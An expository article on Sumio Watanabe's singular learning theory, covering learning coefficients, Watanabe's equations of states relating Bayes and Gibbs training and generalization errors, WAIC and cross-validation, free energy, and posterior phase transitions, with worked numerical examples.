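# Sumio Watanabe's equations of states and phase transitions in Bayesian learning

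## Singular models, their complexity, and four ways to measure error

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that studies models in which many different parameter values give the same predictions, as happens in neural networks. Its founder, Sumio Watanabe, is professor emeritus at the Institute of Science Tokyo (formerly the Tokyo Institute of Technology) and a visiting senior researcher at RIKEN, a Japanese research institute. He proved that four measures of a Bayesian learner's error, two on the data it learned from and two on new data, obey the same relations in a very wide class of models. He also showed that the posterior, the probability distribution over parameters given the data, can jump from one region of parameter space to another as the sample grows. Both results rest on algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. Watanabe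 considers his discovery of that geometry in learning theory to be his main achievement.

### The ingredients

Suppose that n data points X_1, …, X_n come independently from a probability distribution q(x), the true distribution, or "the truth" for short. The statistician does not know q. What she has is a model p(x|w), which gives a probability distribution over x for each value of a parameter w with d components, and a prior φ(w), a distribution over parameters that she chooses before seeing the data. Bayes's rule combines them into the posterior. Watanabe (2007), in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*, writes it with an extra exponent β:

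```
posterior(w) = φ(w) · [ p(X_1|w) · p(X_2|w) · … · p(X_n|w) ]^β / Z
```

Here Z is the constant that makes the total probability equal to one, and β is the inverse temperature, a term from physics. Setting β = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian inference, and β = 0 gives the prior. Larger values concentrate the posterior near the parameters that fit the data best, approaching maximum likelihood as β goes to infinity.

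The distance from the truth to the model at parameter w is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

```
K(w) = ∫ q(x) log [ q(x) / p(x|w) ] dx
```

This is the average log-probability lost per data point by using p(x|w) instead of q(x). It is never negative and is zero exactly when the two distributions agree. If no parameter reproduces q(x), Watanabe subtracts the minimum value of K, so the best parameters still have K = 0.

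### Regular and singular models

Classical statistics assumes that K has a single lowest point and curves upward from it in every direction. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) calls the truth regular for the model when this holds and singular otherwise. In the regular case, the posterior approaches a normal distribution around the best parameter as n grows, with a width proportional to 1/√n. Most textbook formulas for prediction error and model choice depend on the posterior having this normal shape.

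A mixture of two normal distributions is enough to break the assumption. Write N(b,1) for the normal distribution with mean b and variance 1, and take the model

```
p(x|a,b) = (1 − a) N(0,1) + a N(b,1)
```

where a, between 0 and 1, is the share of the population in a second group and b is that group's mean. Let the truth be N(0,1), so that there is really only one group. The model reproduces the truth if a = 0, because the second group is then empty and its mean can be anything. It also reproduces the truth if b = 0, because the two groups then coincide and their shares can be anything. So the true parameters form a cross: the line a = 0 together with the line b = 0.

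The online notes *Illustrating Watanabe’s Singular Learning Theory with a Gaussian Mixture Model* use a Taylor expansion to show that K is approximately ½a²b² near the crossing. K is zero everywhere along both lines, so it does not form a bowl. The same flatness appears in the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply data discriminate between neighbouring parameters. On the line a = 0 the data carry no information about b, and on the line b = 0 they carry none about a. At the crossing, every entry of the matrix is zero.

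This matters in practice because researchers often need to decide whether a population contains one group or two. The usual test compares the log-likelihoods of the two hypotheses. Kariya and Watanabe (2018) point out in *Asymptotic Analysis of the Bayesian Likelihood Ratio for Testing Homogeneity* that, in normal mixtures, the test statistic does not converge to the chi-squared distribution that the standard version of the test assumes.

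Neural networks have the same problem. The network f(x) = a·tanh(bx) outputs zero everywhere if a = 0 or b = 0, so when the true function is zero, the true parameters form the same cross. More generally, Watanabe says that a model with hierarchical layers, hidden variables or grammatical rules is singular. His examples include hidden Markov models, Bayesian networks and reduced rank regressions (linear regressions that pass through a narrow middle layer).

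The companion notes *Regular and Singular Models* call the mixture singular even when the truth is an even mix of N(0,1) and N(0.3,1), because the cross is still there in parameter space. In Watanabe's pairwise sense, however, that truth is regular for the model, because only a = 0.5, b = 0.3 reproduces it and K curves upward around that point. This distinction concerns the limit of large n, and a finite sample can blur it. When *Illustrating Watanabe's Singular Learning Theory with a Gaussian Mixture Model* computes the posterior from 100 points of this even mix, the posterior is smeared along the line b = 0 and looks nothing like a normal distribution. On the cross, where the model is N(0,1), K is only about 0.011 per data point, so 100 points favor the even mix over N(0,1) by about 1.1 units of log-likelihood on average, which is too little to rule the cross out.

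### The learning coefficient and its multiplicity

Counting parameters overstates the complexity of a singular model, since a whole line of correct parameters is easier to land near than a single point. Watanabe's alternative is to ask how much of the prior lies close to the truth. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of the set of parameters where K(w) < ε. As ε shrinks towards zero,

```
V(ε) ≈ C · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)
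```

for some constant C. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers know as the real log canonical threshold, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. A small λ means that V falls slowly as one demands more accuracy. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, describes λ as a generalized dimension of the set of true parameters.

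In a regular model, the set K < ε is roughly an ellipsoid whose radii are proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), which gives λ = d/2 and m = 1, so a regular model with two parameters has λ = 1.

For the cross, take K = a²b² with a uniform prior on the unit square. (The factor ½ and the exact range of b change only the constant C.) The condition a²b² < ε is the same as ab < s, where s = √ε. The strip with a < s satisfies it entirely and has area s. For each larger a, the allowed b run from 0 to s/a, and adding these up from a = s to a = 1 gives s·log(1/s). The total is

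```
V(ε) = √ε · ( 1 + ½ log 1/ε )
```

so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The difference from the regular case is large. With ε = 0.0001 the area is about 0.056, while the area where a² + b² < ε is about 0.00008, some seven hundred times smaller. Reducing ε by another factor of 100 shrinks the regular area by the full factor of 100 and the area around the cross only by about seven. The logarithm comes from the crossing itself: around a stretch of one line that stays away from the other, λ is still 1/2 but m is 1.

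V can be calculated this directly for only a few models. The general method uses the model's zeta function, ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw, whose largest pole (the value of z nearest zero at which the function becomes infinite) is at z = −λ and has order m. For K = a²b² on the unit square, the integral is 1/(2z + 1)², which has a pole of order 2 at z = −1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2, in agreement with the area calculation.

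Resolution of singularities, a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964, makes the pole computable in general. For any set K = 0, however complicated, there are new coordinates u, usually in several overlapping patches, in which K becomes a product of even powers, u_1^(2k_1) · … · u_d^(2k_d). The prior, multiplied by the factor by which the change of coordinates stretches volume, becomes a product of powers |u_1|^(h_1) · … · |u_d|^(h_d) times a positive function. Then λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all patches and all coordinates that appear in K, and m is the largest number of coordinates that attain this value in a single patch. The mixture needs no new coordinates because a²b² is already a product of even powers. Both coordinates have k = 1 and h = 0, so both give 1/2.

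One of Watanabe's examples does need them: K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴, which comes from a small neural network with three parameters. He covers the space with four patches and finds m = 1 and λ = 3/4, half the 3/2 of a regular model with three parameters. One can check λ with two rules he states elsewhere: when K is a sum of functions of separate parameters, their λs add, and when K is a product of such functions, the smallest λ applies. Using c′ = c + ab as a coordinate in place of c leaves volumes unchanged and turns K into c′² + a²b⁴. Here c′² contributes 1/2 and a²b⁴ contributes 1/4, the smaller of 1/2 and 1/4, so the sum is 3/4.

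The value of λ depends on the prior as well as the geometry. If the prior is positive at a true parameter where K has zero curvature in some direction, λ is strictly below d/2. Jeffreys' prior, a standard "objective" choice, is zero at the singularities, which makes λ at least d/2. For some priors, λ does not exist. Watanabe's example is a prior that behaves like exp(−1/‖w‖²) around a single true parameter at the origin, so its mass near that parameter shrinks faster than any power of ε. He excludes such cases by requiring the prior to be an analytic function times a smooth positive one.

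Researchers have calculated λ for many families of models, often with a separate resolution for each. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) is a recent example. These results are also hard to apply in practice. K measures distance from the truth, so λ depends on q, which is unknown.

### Four errors

There are two ways to predict from a posterior. Bayes prediction averages p(x|w) over the whole posterior and uses the resulting distribution. Gibbs prediction draws one parameter at random from the posterior and uses that alone. Each has an error on new data and an error on the training data, which makes four. Write E_w for the average over the posterior and E_X for the average over a new data point from q:

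```
Bayes generalization error   B_g = E_X [ log q(X) − log E_w p(X|w) ]
Bayes training error         B_t = (1/n) Σ_i [ log q(X_i) − log E_w p(X_i|w) ]
Gibbs generalization error   G_g = E_w E_X [ log q(X) − log p(X|w) ]
Gibbs training error         G_t = E_w (1/n) Σ_i [ log q(X_i) − log p(X_i|w) ]
```

B_g is the divergence from the truth to the averaged prediction, and G_g is the posterior average of K(w), so neither can be negative. The Bayes error never exceeds the Gibbs error, on either training data or new data, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms.

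Training errors, however, can be negative. All four errors are measured relative to the true distribution q, so a training error is negative when the fitted model gives the sample a higher probability than q does. This can happen because the posterior, unlike q, has adapted to the random fluctuations in the sample.

A one-parameter example shows the sizes involved. Let the truth be N(0,1), the model N(w,1) with a very broad prior, β = 1 and n = 100. The posterior is then a normal distribution around the sample mean with variance 1/100, and one can compute all four errors exactly. Averaged over possible samples, they are:

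| | On new data | On training data |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 0.0050 | −0.0049 |
| Gibbs | 0.0100 | 0 |

The Gibbs training error is zero only on average. It is negative whenever the sample mean is more than 0.1 from the true mean, which happens in about one sample in three.

These numbers match Watanabe's general formulas for regular models. As n grows, n times the average error tends to d/2 for B_g, −d/2 for B_t, (1/β + 1)d/2 for G_g, and (1/β − 1)d/2 for G_t. In singular models, λ and a second constant, the singular fluctuation, replace the parameter count in these limits.

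Nobody can calculate the errors from data alone, because their formulas contain q. Dropping log q from them gives the corresponding losses, and the two training losses need only the model and the sample. On average, each loss equals its error plus the entropy of the true distribution, which does not depend on the model. For N(0,1) the entropy is about 1.419, so in the example the Bayes training loss averages 1.414 and the Bayes generalization loss averages 1.424.

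### The vocabulary of physics

In statistical mechanics, a system in equilibrium at inverse temperature β occupies a state of energy H with probability proportional to e^(−βH). The posterior has the same form if one takes the energy to be minus the log-likelihood. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, sets out the correspondence for physicists:

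| Statistical mechanics | Bayesian learning |
|---|---|
| State of the system | Parameter w |
| Random interactions | Random data |
| Energy H (the Hamiltonian) | Minus the log-likelihood of the data |
| Equilibrium distribution | Posterior |
| Partition function Z | At β = 1, the probability that model and prior give to the data |
| Free energy, −(1/β) log Z | At β = 1, minus the logarithm of that probability |
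| Temperature, 1/β | How loosely the posterior follows the data |

The energy depends on the data, so it is random, like the energy of a spin glass, a magnet whose atoms interact with random strengths. It also grows in proportion to n, so adding data concentrates the posterior much as cooling concentrates a physical system in its lowest-energy states. But physicists often let the number of components of w go to infinity, whereas Watanabe's theorems are about a fixed model as n grows.

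The term "equation of state" also comes from thermodynamics, where it means a relation among bulk quantities of a system in equilibrium. The ideal gas law, for example, relates pressure, volume and temperature without reference to the motion of individual molecules. The four errors are bulk quantities too, since each is an average over the posterior. Watanabe called his relations among them equations of states because they hold for any true distribution, model, prior and singularities, within the technical conditions of his proof. The closest comparison is the ideal gas law, which has the same form for every dilute gas, whereas the equations of state of denser substances vary by substance.

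## The equations of states and what they let one estimate

Watanabe's two equations predict how much worse a Bayesian learner will do on new data than it did on its training data:

```
E[B_g] − E[B_t] = 2β ( E[G_t] − E[B_t] ) + o(1/n)
E[G_g] − E[G_t] = 2β ( E[G_t] − E[B_t] ) + o(1/n)
```

Here E is the average over all possible training samples, and o(1/n) is a remainder that shrinks faster than 1/n. Both equations have the same right-hand side, which contains only training errors. Subtracting one training error from the other cancels log q, so a statistician can compute the difference from her sample without knowing the true distribution q.

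Subtracting the first equation from the second gives what Watanabe calls a conservation law:

```
E[G_g] − E[B_g] = E[G_t] − E[B_t] + o(1/n)
```

Predicting with one parameter drawn at random from the posterior, instead of with the posterior average, therefore increases the error by the same amount on new data as on the training data. For large n, this holds for each sample as well as on average, and Watanabe shows that it is the only conservation law the equations imply.

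### The singular fluctuation

These relations leave the size of the errors open. Watanabe's third theorem brings in the learning coefficient: the two Gibbs errors add up to 2λ/(βn), again for each large sample. That makes three relations among four errors, so one more number determines them all. He uses the singular fluctuation ν, which he defines as the limit of nβ(E[G_t] − E[B_t]). As n grows,

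```
n E[B_g] → (λ − ν)/β + ν
n E[B_t] → (λ − ν)/β − ν
n E[G_g] → λ/β + ν
n E[G_t] → λ/β − ν
```

so the gap between training and generalization is 2ν/n for Bayes and Gibbs prediction alike.

A regular model with two parameters has λ = ν = 1 if it contains the true distribution. With n = 100 and β = 1, the Bayes error is 0.01 on new data and −0.01 on training data, and the Gibbs error is 0.02 on new data and 0 on training data. The two training errors differ by 0.01. For both Bayes and Gibbs, the error on new data exceeds the training error by 0.02, twice that difference, which agrees with the equations of states.

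In singular models λ and ν generally differ, and ν, unlike λ, can change with β. At β = 1, ν cancels out of the Bayes generalization error, leaving λ/n, but it still determines how far the training error falls below λ/n. In 2010 Watanabe could cite exact values of λ for several singular models but no exact values of ν, so he had to estimate ν by simulation.

### Why singularities do not break the relations

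The proof first discards most of the parameter space. The posterior weight of parameters where K(w) exceeds some small ε falls exponentially in n, while the weight near the true parameters falls only like a power of n. The distant parameters therefore contribute nothing at order 1/n.

Watanabe then applies resolution of singularities to the remaining region, which turns K into a product of even powers, abbreviated u^(2k). The log density ratio log[q(x)/p(x|w)] also factors, into u^k times a well-behaved function a(x,u). This second factorization is the important one because it makes the sampling noise divided by √K a finite function in the new coordinates. In the original coordinates, that ratio is undefined at a true parameter, where K is zero.

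The log-likelihood ratio of the whole sample, truth against model, now has a standard form:

```
n·u^(2k) − √n·u^k·ξ_n(u)
```

The first term is the average loss from departing from the true distribution, and the second is the noise. Because ξ_n(u) is a sum of n independent terms divided by √n, it converges to a Gaussian process ξ(u), a random function whose values at any set of points are jointly normal. For a regular model, a normal random vector is enough here. Let t = n·u^(2k). In the limit, the posterior density of t is proportional to t^(λ−1)·exp(−βt + β√t·ξ(u)). If ⟨ ⟩ denotes the average over this limiting posterior, then nG_g tends to ⟨t⟩ and nG_t tends to ⟨t − √t·ξ⟩.

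Two integrations by parts finish the argument. The first, over t, gives 2⟨t⟩ − ⟨√t·ξ⟩ = 2λ/β, which is the relation for the sum of the Gibbs errors. The second, over the noise, uses the identity E[g·F(g)] = E[F′(g)] for a standard normal variable g to turn the average of ⟨√t·ξ⟩, which is the Gibbs gap, into 2β times the difference between the two generalization errors. The conservation law, which Watanabe derives separately from a Taylor expansion of the Bayes errors, replaces that difference with the one between the training errors. The singularities affect λ and the covariance of ξ, but the two integrations do not depend on their values.

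### What "any true distribution" means

The 2007 preprint says that the equations hold for any true distribution, but its theorems assume that the true distribution is realizable, meaning that some parameter reproduces it exactly. They also assume that the data are independent, that the parameter set is closed and bounded, and that the log density ratio has finite sixth moments and is analytic in the parameters (locally a convergent power series).

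*Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case* (Watanabe, 2009) drops the realizability assumption for regular models. There λ is still d/2, but ν becomes ½tr(IJ⁻¹), where, at the best parameter, J is the curvature matrix of the expected loss and I is the average outer product of the log-likelihood's gradient with itself. The two matrices are equal when the model contains the truth. If the model is N(w,1) but the data have variance 4, then I = 4, J = 1 and ν = 2, so the gap is 4/n, four times the 1/n that counting parameters would suggest.

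The remaining case, a singular model that does not contain the true distribution, needs an extra condition. *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory* (Watanabe, 2010) requires the excess loss of a parameter near the optimum to be at least a fixed multiple of its divergence from the best prediction. Watanabe's 2024 review states the condition as relatively finite variance, which means that the mean square of the log density ratio is at most a constant times its mean.

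In his counterexample, the true distribution is a normal distribution in the plane, centered at the origin with unit variance in each direction, and the model can place its center only on the curve (a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)). Near a = 0 this curve almost follows the unit circle around the origin. Moving along it from a = 0 changes the predictions in proportion to a but raises the loss by only a⁴/2, so sampling noise outweighs the increase in loss. The excess losses then shrink like n^(−2/3) instead of 1/n, and the formulas in λ and ν fail. The equations of states still hold at the slower rate. Watanabe took this as a sign of a more general law, which he did not prove.

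### WAIC

The first equation also holds for losses, because on average they all differ from the errors by the same constant. Write BL_t and GL_t for the Bayes and Gibbs training losses. Watanabe's widely applicable information criterion is

```
WAIC = BL_t + 2β ( GL_t − BL_t )
```

Its average equals the average Bayes generalization loss up to o(1/n). Starting from GL_t instead of BL_t gives a version for Gibbs prediction.

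Most users know a different form, which comes from expanding the logarithm of an average. For one data point,

```
log E_w[p(X_i|w)] ≈ E_w[log p(X_i|w)] + ½ Var_w[log p(X_i|w)]
```

where Var_w is the variance over the posterior. The left side is minus the point's Bayes loss and the first term on the right is minus its Gibbs loss, so the two losses differ by half the variance. Substituting this into the definition gives

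```
WAIC = BL_t + (β/n) V,   where V = Σ_i Var_w[log p(X_i|w)]
```

To calculate it, one draws a few thousand parameters from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, evaluates the log-likelihood of every data point at each draw, and takes averages and variances. Watanabe suggests checking whether n is large enough for the theory to apply by comparing the two forms.

The average of V tends to 2ν/β. In a regular model that contains the truth, V at β = 1 is about d, so WAIC agrees with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds d/n to the training loss. If a regular model does not contain the truth, WAIC agrees with Takeuchi's correction of AIC, which replaces d with tr(IJ⁻¹). V still exists in singular models, where J⁻¹ may not.

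WAIC estimates prediction error. Free energy, the other main criterion for comparing Bayesian models, can favor a different model.

### A test on reduced rank regression

In an experiment in the 2007 preprint, the model predicts six outputs from six inputs through a middle layer of H units. The true matrix had rank 3, the noise had standard deviation 0.1, and β was 1. Watanabe drew 25 training sets of 500 points each and approximated each posterior with 2,000 sampled parameters. The table gives averages, with standard deviations across the training sets in parentheses. The last column is d/(2n), the error of a regular model with the same number of parameters.

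| H | Theory, λ/n | Measured Bayes generalization error | WAIC | Regular count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0270 | 0.0284 (0.0074) | 0.0251 (0.0069) | 0.036 |
| 4 | 0.0300 | 0.0308 (0.0077) | 0.0272 (0.0082) | 0.048 |
| 5 | 0.0320 | 0.0330 (0.0084) | 0.0302 (0.0087) | 0.060 |
| 6 | 0.0340 | 0.0350 (0.0088) | 0.0314 (0.0098) | 0.072 |

The theoretical value is within about 5% of the measured error in every row, while the regular count is too high by a quarter at H = 3 and by a factor of two at H = 6. Much of this excess comes from redundancy, since many pairs of matrices have the same product. Removing the redundancy does not make the model regular, though. At H = 4 the product has only 32 free dimensions, and a regular model with 32 parameters would have an error of 0.032, still above the theoretical 0.030.

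WAIC averages 9 to 12% below the measured error. With only 25 training sets, each average is uncertain by about 0.0015 to 0.002, so chance could explain the shortfall. For someone with a single dataset, the variation in WAIC between training sets matters more. Average WAIC is lowest at the true rank, H = 3, but it rises by only 0.002 at H = 4, while its standard deviation is about 0.008. Some of that variation presumably affects both models alike and would cancel when they are compared on the same data, but the published figures do not show how much. The models that were too small were easy to reject because their WAIC averaged 6.21 at H = 1 and 2.99 at H = 2.

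### Cross-validation, and how far to trust one estimate

Leave-one-out cross-validation is an older way to estimate performance on new data. One removes each data point in turn, computes the posterior from the rest, scores the prediction for the missing point, and averages the scores. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, proved that at β = 1 the result differs from WAIC by a random amount of order 1/n². The errors that both methods estimate are of order 1/n, so in theory they are interchangeable for large samples.

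He also proved something less convenient. Let C_v be the cross-validation error, meaning the cross-validation loss minus the loss of the best parameter on the same sample. At β = 1,

```
B_g + C_v = 2λ/n + o_p(1/n)
```

where o_p(1/n) is a random remainder that becomes negligible compared with 1/n. Both errors average λ/n, and their sum is almost fixed. So in a sample where cross-validation gives an unusually low error, the actual generalization error is unusually high.

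The earlier one-parameter example (true mean 0, n = 100) shows why. Its posterior centers on the sample mean, and V/n is about 0.01 whatever that mean happens to be:

| Sample mean | Generalization error | WAIC's estimate of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 0.020 | −0.010 |

As the sample mean moves away from the true mean, predictions for new data get worse, and the fit to the sample, relative to the true distribution's fit, improves by the same amount. One cannot tell from the sample how far its mean is from the true mean.

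Watanabe checked this with a small neural network that had three inputs, three hidden units and three outputs, with 18 parameters. The data came from a network with one hidden unit, in 100 training sets of 200 points. The generalization error averaged 0.0264 (standard deviation 0.0120), the cross-validation error 0.0298 (0.0137) and WAIC 0.0278 (0.0134). Across training sets, cross-validation and WAIC had a correlation of 0.996 with each other, but their correlations with the generalization error they were meant to estimate were −0.85 and −0.87. The sum of the generalization and cross-validation errors had a standard deviation of only 0.0071. He estimated λ at about 5.6 and ν at about 7.9, while a regular model with 18 parameters would have 9 for both.

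WAIC and cross-validation are therefore right on average over datasets, but on a particular dataset they tend to deviate from their average in the opposite direction to the generalization error. A model whose score is lower by much more than the typical scatter is probably better. A small difference is weak evidence, and a low score does not indicate that the posterior is close to the truth. AIC has the same weakness in regular models, so singularities are not the cause. According to the abstract of a 2023 talk, *Bias and Variance of Bayes Cross Validation in Singular Learning Theory*, there is a more accurate method than leave-one-out.

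Exact leave-one-out cross-validation requires computing n posteriors, which is slow, so people usually compute one posterior and reweight it to imitate the removal of each point. At β = 1 this requires the posterior average of 1/p(X_i|w), which a single influential data point can make unstable. WAIC avoids that average but relies on n being large. Watanabe notes that in regression, leave-one-out requires the inputs to be independent, while WAIC requires only that the outputs be independent given the inputs. Both methods need an accurate sample from the posterior, which is hard to get when the posterior spreads along a singular set. Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013) point out in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* that both also require the analyst to divide the data into separate and ideally conditionally independent pieces. This is awkward for a time series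 or a network of linked people.

The deviance information criterion (DIC), another common choice, fails more badly in singular models. Its original version evaluates the model at the posterior mean of the parameters. Two networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units compute the same function, but averaging their weights generally gives a network that computes a different one. In Watanabe's experiment, this version of DIC averaged −35.1, while the actual error was 0.026.

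### Is the singular fluctuation a specific heat?

In physics, the variance of a system's energy at equilibrium determines its specific heat, which measures how much energy it takes to warm the system. ν also measures a variance, so it can be compared to specific heat. Plummer (2026), in *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning*, claims that at β = 1, half of V exactly equals half the curvature of the free energy with respect to β.

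The proof has a gap. The curvature is, up to sign, the posterior variance of the total log-likelihood (a standard result). Plummer then equates this variance with V, the sum of the variances of the individual log-likelihoods, which ignores the covariances between them. These covariances are not zero because every term depends on the same w.

The model N(w,1) shows the size of the mistake. Let x̄ be the sample mean. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood of one point is

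```
(X_i − x̄)(w − x̄) − ½(w − x̄)²
```

The first term dominates each point's variance, and the variances add up to about 1. In the total log-likelihood, however, the first terms cancel because the deviations X_i − x̄ sum to zero, leaving −(n/2)(w − x̄)², whose posterior variance is 1/2. For a regular model with d parameters that contains the truth, V is about d and the variance of the total is about d/2.

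Watanabe's 2010 formulas give different limits for the two quantities in general. At β = 1, the average of V tends to 2ν, while the average variance of the total tends to λ + ν′(1), where ν′ is the derivative of ν with respect to β. For his neural network, these limits are about 15.8 and 9.2. Dropping the factor of one half and equating ν with the whole variance of the total is correct in the regular case, where both are d/2, but not in the network, where ν is 7.9 and the variance is 9.2.

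Plummer also ran simulations on normal mixtures and reduced rank regression, in which the estimated ν fell smoothly as β rose from 0.25 to 2. In the mixtures, the posterior variance of the share of data points assigned to each group also fell smoothly. These trends fit a loose analogy with specific heat but cannot confirm the identity, because the preprint treats the two variances as interchangeable when it defines the estimator. A follow-up, Plummer (2026), *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, correctly lists the variance of the total as heat capacity and V as a separate "WAIC complexity". It still describes ν as the curvature of the free energy, although Watanabe defines ν in terms of V.

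## Free energy and the jumps of the posterior as data accumulate

WAIC estimates how well a model will predict the next data point. Statisticians also compare Bayesian models by the probability that each gives to the whole sample. Minus the logarithm of that probability is the free energy, which at β = 1 is

```
F_n = −log ∫ φ(w) · p(X_1|w) · … · p(X_n|w) dw
```

Write L_n(w) for the average of −log p(X_i|w) over the sample, L(w) for its average over new data, and w_0 for a best parameter. Watanabe's free energy formula is

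```
F_n = n·L_n(w_0) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1)
```

where O_p(1) is a random remainder that stays bounded as n grows. The first term measures fit and the next two penalize complexity. An early proof of the penalty is in Watanabe (1999), in *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation*.

The penalty comes from V(ε), the prior probability of the parameters with K(w) < ε. If one ignores sampling noise and divides out the fit at w_0, the integrand becomes e^(−nK(w)). This is close to 1 where K is well below 1/n and close to 0 where K is well above it, so the integral is roughly V(1/n). That volume is proportional to n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1), and its negative logarithm gives the two penalty terms.

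The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) combines the fit of the maximum likelihood parameter with a penalty of (d/2) log n. In regular models, where λ = d/2 and m = 1, BIC differs from the free energy only by a bounded amount. In singular models its penalty is too large. For the two-group mixture with only one real group, *Illustrating Watanabe’s Singular Learning Theory with a Gaussian Mixture Model* gives a penalty of ½ log n − log log n, while BIC's is log n. At n = 100 the two penalties are 0.8 and 4.6, ignoring constants.

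Because λ depends on the unknown true distribution, Watanabe devised an estimate of the free energy that does not require knowing λ, called the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC). It is the average of the total loss n·L_n(w) over parameters sampled from the posterior at β = 1/log n. As n grows, its difference from the free energy becomes negligible compared with log n.

### From free energy to prediction

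At β = 1, the probability that the Bayes prediction gives to the next data point is the probability of n + 1 points divided by the probability of the first n. Taking minus the logarithm gives F_(n+1) − F_n. Averaging over samples and subtracting the entropy S of the true distribution then gives the generalization error:

```
E[B_g] = E[F_(n+1)] − E[F_n] − S
```

This relation holds exactly for every n. Kaji's doctoral thesis, *Phase Transition in Variational Bayes Learning and Optimal Design of Prior Distribution* (2011), which Watanabe examined, credits it to a 1990 paper by Levin, Tishby and Solla.

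If the model contains the truth, the fit term grows by S on average with each new observation, and this growth cancels in the Bayes error. The λ log n term grows by about λ/n, which matches the Bayes error at β = 1 from Watanabe's other formulas. The log log n term subtracts only about (m − 1)/(n log n). Taking the difference between free energies at consecutive sample sizes does not prove this result, because a bounded remainder could change by more than 1/n from one sample size to the next.

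Free energy is the sum of the losses from predicting each data point using only the earlier ones, so a model's poor early predictions still count after its later ones improve. Generalization error measures only the next prediction. Watanabe notes in his 2022 review that the model and prior that minimize one generally do not minimize the other.

Free energy can select the model that predicts worse. In *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine*, Watanabe and Amari compare a regression model with one output weight and N input weights to a model that predicts zero everywhere. They let the truth approach zero as n grows, so that its divergence from the zero model is c/n. The larger model's total advantage in fit then stays around c, while its penalty grows like ½ log n, so for large n free energy selects the zero model. With N = 4, however, the larger model's error is always below 2/n,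 and the zero model's error is 3/n if c = 3.

### Splitting the posterior into regions

The same trade-off between fit and complexity applies to different regions of a single model. Watanabe gives a short derivation in his 2024 review. He writes the prior as a sum of J smooth pieces, each of which is zero outside its own patch of parameter space. The probability of the data then becomes a sum of J integrals, one per patch. Minus the logarithm of each integral is a local free energy F_k, and

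```
posterior probability of patch k = e^(−F_k) / ( e^(−F_1) + … + e^(−F_J) )
```

The sum in the denominator is at least as large as its largest term and at most J times that term. Hence

```
min F_k − log J ≤ F_n ≤ min F_k
```

so the total free energy equals the lowest local one to within log J, which does not grow with n. Applying the free energy formula to each patch gives

```
F_k = n·L(w_k) + λ_k log n + O(log log n)
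```

where w_k is the best parameter in the patch and λ_k is its learning coefficient. (This version uses the expected loss L, leaving out the sampling noise in L_n.) Once one patch has a local free energy several units below all the others, it holds nearly all of the posterior.

Now compare two regions, one simpler and one more accurate. Let ΔL be the amount by which the accurate region's loss is lower and Δλ the amount by which its learning coefficient is higher. Their local free energies are equal when

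```
n / log n = Δλ / ΔL
```

Below this n, apart from the smallest samples, the simpler region has more of the posterior, and above it the more accurate one does. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) call the n at which two regions swap order the "critical sample size". A region with both lower loss and lower λ has more of the posterior at every n, apart from the effect of constants. Increasing n therefore tends to move the posterior toward lower loss and higher complexity.

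A regular model can also have several separate minima. If the loss curves upward in every direction around each of them, every λ_k equals d/2 and the log n terms cancel. The posterior can then switch between them only because of constants such as the prior density at each minimum and its width.

Chen and colleagues trace the idea to section 7.6 of Watanabe's 2009 book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, where they find the first allusion to a local learning coefficient. They also cite section 9.4 of his 2018 book *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics* and a 2020 talk, *Cross Validation, Information Criterion and Phase Transition*. In the 2024 review, Watanabe connects the jumps to deep learning. He says that even a huge sample is far from infinite for a deep network, so the posterior may not have settled near the best parameters. He warns that the jumps make it hard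 to tell whether learning has gone wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose a complex region contains the truth and has λ = 2, while a simple region has λ = 1 but a loss 0.01 higher per data point. Ignoring constants, the odds in favor of the simple region are n·e^(−0.01n) to 1. Each region's own generalization error is its excess loss plus λ/n.

| n | Posterior odds | Error of simple region | Error of complex region |
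|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 to 1 for simple | 0.030 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 37 to 1 for simple | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 400 | 7 to 1 for simple | 0.0125 | 0.005 |
| 647 | even | 0.0115 | 0.0031 |
| 1,000 | 22 to 1 for complex | 0.011 | 0.002 |
| 2,000 | 240,000 to 1 for complex | 0.0105 | 0.001 |

The difference between the two regions' prediction errors is the rate at which the log odds change, so the simple region's lead is largest when those errors are equal, at n = 100. After that, the complex region predicts each new point better, but it needs another 547 points to overcome the simple region's lead.

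At n = 400 the posterior puts most of its weight on a region whose expected error is two and a half times the other's. Watanabe points out in the 2024 review that, in general, the posterior concentrates on the region with the lowest free energy, which need not have the lowest generalization error. Bayes prediction averages over both regions, but at n = 400 the better one has a weight of only about 12%.

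The figure of 647 depends heavily on the neglected terms. The switch moves to about n = 912 if the complex region's prior probability is a tenth of the simple region's, and to about n = 358 if it is ten times the simple region's. With equal prior probabilities but multiplicity 2 in the complex region, the switch comes at about n = 425.

### Is it a phase transition?

In physics, a phase transition is abrupt only in the thermodynamic limit, in which the number of components goes to infinity. Watanabe writes in the 2024 review that this limit may not exist for layered networks with complicated singularities, because their structure is not homogeneous. He leaves open how to study their large-scale behavior without such a limit.

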